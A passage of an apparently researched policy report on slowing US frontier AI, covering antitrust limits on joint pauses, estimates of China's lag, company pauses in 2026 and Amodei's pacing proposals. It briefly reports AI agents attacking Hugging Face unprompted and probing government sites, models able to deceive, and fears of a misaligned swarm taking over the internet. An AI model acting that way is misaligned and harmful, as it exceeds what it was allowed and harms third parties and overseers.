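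Being ahead may make a government less willing to break this deadlock. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. He expects Americans to take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously, but to think the situation is fine because they are winning.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped improve Plan A before it came out, criticized *AI 2040* for putting the race with China at the center. He thought domestic concerns might matter more to each country's AI policy. Kokotajlo largely agreed and called the scenario "too DC-brained". *AI 2040* had assumed that America can't regulate AI until others do, although much of the American public already wants strict rules whatever other countries decide. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then approach China if it races ahead.

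The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers within a jurisdiction build AI above a given level of capability. That jurisdiction can be the United States alone. The group thinks the government could already require American companies to do this, with almost no preparation.

Kokotajlo himself suggests limiting research compute. He estimates that frontier companies spend perhaps half of their compute on research and training. He would cut this to 20 percent and leave the rest for serving customers. Officials could check compliance fairly easily, and customers might pay less. He guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50 percent. Gan's square-root rule gives a slowdown of 37 percent at any given level of capability. If the best foreign developer kept its normal pace, a nine-month lead would then last about two years.

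Kokotajlo doesn't expect Chinese AI to keep its normal pace if American AI slows, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. He therefore thinks slowing American AI may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI, a stronger version of the point Greenblatt and Larsen had made. He admits that he hasn't worked out the proposal in detail, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their work leaks. But if he is even partly right, a government that refuses to slow down because of China is overestimating what it would lose.

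### Whether the law lets companies agree to slow down

Two companies that agree to pause together may be breaking American competition law, which poses little risk to a company that pauses alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example.

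A coordinated pause looks a lot like one, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the companies set this up:

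- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still limits what another can produce.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court may find it illegal *per se*.

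The terms that make a pause dependable also make it riskier in court. Firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help prove that an agreement existed.

Even a court that applied the rule of reason might not accept safety as a defense. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the premise that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can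 sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a company that was about to build AGI safely, and to "start assisting" it, could have violated antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) attributes the problem to the second half of the promise. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other company's consent to assist it, and together they might be agreeing to restrict output.

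Existing antitrust exceptions don't help much. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from being ruled illegal *per se* and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that limit output. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters had asked them to protect safety work.

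Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to allow temporary limits on output, provided they address a specific danger and officials can review them. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Until then, companies could ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan.

People disagree about how far any antitrust protection should go. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, would apply the rule of reason to coordination on safety testing and add safe harbors where appropriate. A writer in ProMarket warned that an alliance of AI companies could violate Section 1 even if it was formed to share information and best practices to guard against an existential risk. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together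 on safety standards.

The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Assefi, left the question open in April 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* quotes him as open to "creative solutions" but determined to crack down on unlawful collaboration. He declined to discuss a recent Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. Companies may find that cooperation easier to defend in Washington than a joint pause, because it protects the American lead instead of spending it, though no court has compared the two.

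Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also considers it the least likely solution to pass soon. The companies therefore have a real legal reason to say that a joint pause needs the government. That reason doesn't excuse a leading company from pausing alone, and Washington could remove much of the legal risk by issuing new guidance, without ordering a slowdown or waiting for China. Felstead would keep any such protection narrow, so that companies can't use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

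## 2026: how large the American lead is, and who has slowed down

Companies and officials both cite China when they explain why they can't slow down, so it matters how far behind China is. Several groups estimated the gap in 2026, mostly by testing Chinese models, and their results range from about four to eight months. Plans to spend a national lead on safety usually assume a lead of a year or more.

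### How far behind China's models are

The most direct comparison comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used a suite of benchmarks to compare the best publicly released American and Chinese models over time, and concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

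Other groups compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into an index of general capability. In May it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

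Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so that doesn't mean the gap had started growing again.

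*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the overall American lead at six to seven months.

| Source | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general capability | About 8 months |
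| AISI, July | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American AI overall | 6 to 7 months |

A model can also be close to the leading models on some tasks and far behind on others. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test measures how far a model gets in turning 41 security flaws from Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels and was well behind the leading American models. Distillation might explain this, since it may help a model more with common tasks than with the hardest ones.

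None of these figures measures how far apart the two countries are in automating AI research. That gap would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

### Why a model's lag is not the same as a national lead

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models in these tests were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. But if a Chinese company kept a better model closed, China would be closer to the United States than the open-weight figures suggest. The figures would also be a poor measure of China's position if an American company released the best open-weight model.

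These comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally. That matters more when companies hold models back for safety reasons, as Anthropic did that autumn.

A model's lag also differs from the lead that matters for planning a pause, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a closed model first scored as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that score. By June, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

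So GLM's developer, Z.ai, still had nine points to gain. It could gain them in 3.4 months only if it improved as fast as the closed models just had. At a hypothetical 1.5 points a month, it would need six months.

Public benchmarks may also make Chinese models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the real gap would be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret. Some of those companies may run the models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

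The longest estimate, eight months, is a third of Aschenbrenner's two years and less than the 12 months at the bottom of Anthropic's target, though it is longer than the two-month lead in *AI 2027*. It falls within the two to nine months that Greenblatt assigned to a leading company and below the one to three years he assigned to a government. A government that stopped every American company might therefore get no more time than Greenblatt expected one company to get, unless it could also slow China down.

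### Anthropic's pause clause and the pauses of the summer

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted a new Responsible Scaling Policy that weakened the company's 2023 promise to pause development when it couldn't meet safety standards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

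The new clause nearly makes spending a lead company policy, since Anthropic would pause only while it was well ahead. But American competitors count too. In September, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two are about level, Anthropic has no significant lead, even if both are seven months ahead of China. Under such a clause, a country can have a large lead without any of its companies having a reason to use it.

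The companies that paused that summer did so in response to safety incidents, without waiting until they were comfortably ahead.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning for a frontier model | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
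| OpenAI, late September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes its August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Anthropic also halted its external cyber evaluations. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. By late November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

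A pause to fix a fault ends when the company thinks it has fixed the fault, whatever its rivals are doing. It is easier to justify than a pause that depends on a lead, because the company can point to something that went wrong. But it tends to come after the harm, and a few weeks is short compared with the time most alignment researchers want.

### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

In September Amodei (2026), the head of a frontier company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. The title echoes that of the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

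Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, might be able to take over the internet.

Amodei doesn't think the pause proposed in 2023 made sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have much more to study. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. The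 argument for a surgical pause was the same, though Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
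3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with close attention to how each side could verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting people watch is not the same as slowing down. But evaluators could make the second step easier, because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if each can check whether the others are cheating. That step would also need an antitrust exemption from the US government. For the third step, Amodei suggests an international speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, which he compares to the SALT agreements that limited nuclear missiles. He considers such a limit barely possible.

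Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei on China. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their authoritarian rivals. If they slow down more than that, he thinks, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room".

This limit makes his extra year or two hard to get. For a seven-month lead, the table shows how fast China could go, compared with its normal pace, without overtaking the United States before the delay ended.

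| Total delay to American AI | If American companies stop | If American companies run at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58 percent of its normal pace | 79 percent |
| 2 years | 29 percent | 65 percent |

If American AI development runs at half speed, the policies that hold China back don't have to be as effective, but they have to work for longer. Delaying American AI by one year takes two years at half speed, and delaying it by two years takes four. The lead could also change a great deal in that time.

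Other company heads mostly supported Amodei. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

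### What governments did

Trump refused to slow down. He argued that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). He treated the lead as something to protect rather than use. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was also hostile, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global AI governance.

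The newspaper had some grounds for its complaint. Amodei asks China to join an agreement eventually, but he first wants to restrict its access to chips, which is supposed to let the United States slow down. Chinese leaders may reasonably doubt that a country that uses a pause to justify chip controls is offering them a deal between equals.

At the end of September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries had agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These agreements might help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they don't oblige either side to slow down.

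On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but sets no common pace. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could put the public at risk by breaking its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

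Washington had already shown that it could interfere with frontier models much more directly. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. But cutting customers off from existing models is different from slowing work on new ones.

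### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

In the table above, China's pace doesn't depend on what American companies do. People who studied the question that autumn thought that it did, and that a slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than Amodei's limit suggests.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Besides copying models and stealing secrets, they can use methods that American companies have already shown to work and buy the same training tasks more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

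The article considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research. Chinese companies would gain some ground, but they probably wouldn't take the lead, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute and they are short of chips. They would also have fewer new American ideas to copy. In the second, American companies keep building but hold new models back for longer before release. The real gap might stay the same or grow, because Chinese companies would get each model later. But, as with the release approvals Amodei proposed in June, safety researchers would gain little extra time before the next model.

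ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first getting China to agree. The argument is strongest for a modest slowdown. If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies could keep learning for some time from what had already been released, and their own research would continue. Copying can help them match American models but not surpass them, so their progress might not slow until most of the lead was gone.

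Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a different reason for confidence. He thinks the important American advantage is having nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can put more AI to work in the economy and, if necessary, the military. As AI improves, he expects compute to turn into speed and labor increasingly directly.

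By Gan's square-root rule, nine times the compute would make American research three times as fast at any given level of capability. That difference in speed would have widened the gap quickly, but AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks narrowed between 2025 and 2026. One likely reason is copying. Another is that American companies divide the country's compute among themselves, an objection Parrack also considers. If four companies shared it equally and China put all of its compute into one project, each American company would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project and would be one and a half times as fast. Parrack's argument therefore applies better to the future than to the present, and it depends on export controls continuing to work.

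The American lead may have been growing. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, cited a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation had noticeably slowed Chinese progress within weeks. The columnist thought the lead had been growing even before that. This evidence is second-hand, and a few weeks is a short time in which to judge chip controls, since companies can keep using the chips they already have.

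### November: waiting periods and a delayed model

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, in a second part of his essay. He now asked Congress for five rules, which InfoCom lists:

- Companies assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Evaluators inside the companies get access like that of employees.
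- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve future ones.
- Authorities can block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain thresholds and safeguards haven't kept up.

The fourth and fifth rules would slow the whole American frontier. If a company finished three new models a year, it would spend 180 to 270 days of that year waiting to use its newest model for research. Progress would slow by much less than this, because the company could still use older models while it waited. The wait would slow progress most when each new model greatly speeds up research, as it would in an intelligence explosion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

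Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but of only 14 days, though it might become longer. At three models a year, that adds up to six weeks a year. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment work and the protection of its models' weights, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one.

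InfoCom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, unlike in the summer. Anthropic had gone public by then, which could make it harder to delay products, although shareholders might also value better security.

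OpenAI proposed measuring the pace of progress by how the perplexity of pretrained models improves over time. It published its own figures and asked other companies to do the same, as thezvi notes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A shared measure would help if companies ever agreed on a speed limit, but a company could keep to a limit on pretraining perplexity while its models improved quickly through reinforcement learning.

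The promise to install evaluators was also proving hard to carry out. thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. This weakens Amodei's plan, because he expects evaluators to make any agreement on pacing verifiable.

On China, Amodei again asked for tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centers and distillation. He argued that the United States had a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, but he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

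In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied the next day that a domestic slowdown was not enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping in safety research, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He would have the country pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as it could without losing.

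Amodei would use the lead to be careful while staying ahead, but Lifland would use it mainly to make an agreement possible. Lifland's plan needs a shorter lead, since the pause has to last only until the talks succeed or fail, but it uses some of that lead before anybody knows whether China will respond. If an attempt took four months and failed, a seven-month lead would shrink to about three, and the United States would then have to decide how much it could slow down and still stay ahead.

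### Whether anyone has spent a national lead

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 because of safety incidents. But by early December, no common pause had covered every American developer, and the White House accord didn't require one.

Anthropic's delay until January came closest to the proposal to spend a lead on safety. The company slowed capability work without waiting for an accident and moved staff to safety work. Meanwhile, OpenAI released new models and Google's Gemini Neon was getting very favorable reviews. Anthropic was spending any lead it had over these companies, or falling behind if it was level with them. In either case, the delay would not take six weeks off the American lead over China, because that lead depends on whichever American company is in front.

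The burden on Anthropic is real and might discourage other companies from following its example. A national rule would divide the burden more evenly, but the government has argued against one because it wants to keep the lead and fears that China will close the gap.

Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, that the United States should increase its lead first and would then feel more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, none of them seemed to have a clear answer. She thinks the difficulty is partly psychological, because many people still remember the shock of DeepSeek's success and suspect that China has some advantage that tests don't show. They may mistake China's ambitions for achievements, or assume that resources such as electricity will automatically produce better AI.

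If Qian is right, the government won't slow down even with better measurements or a longer lead, because officials will always want a larger lead first.
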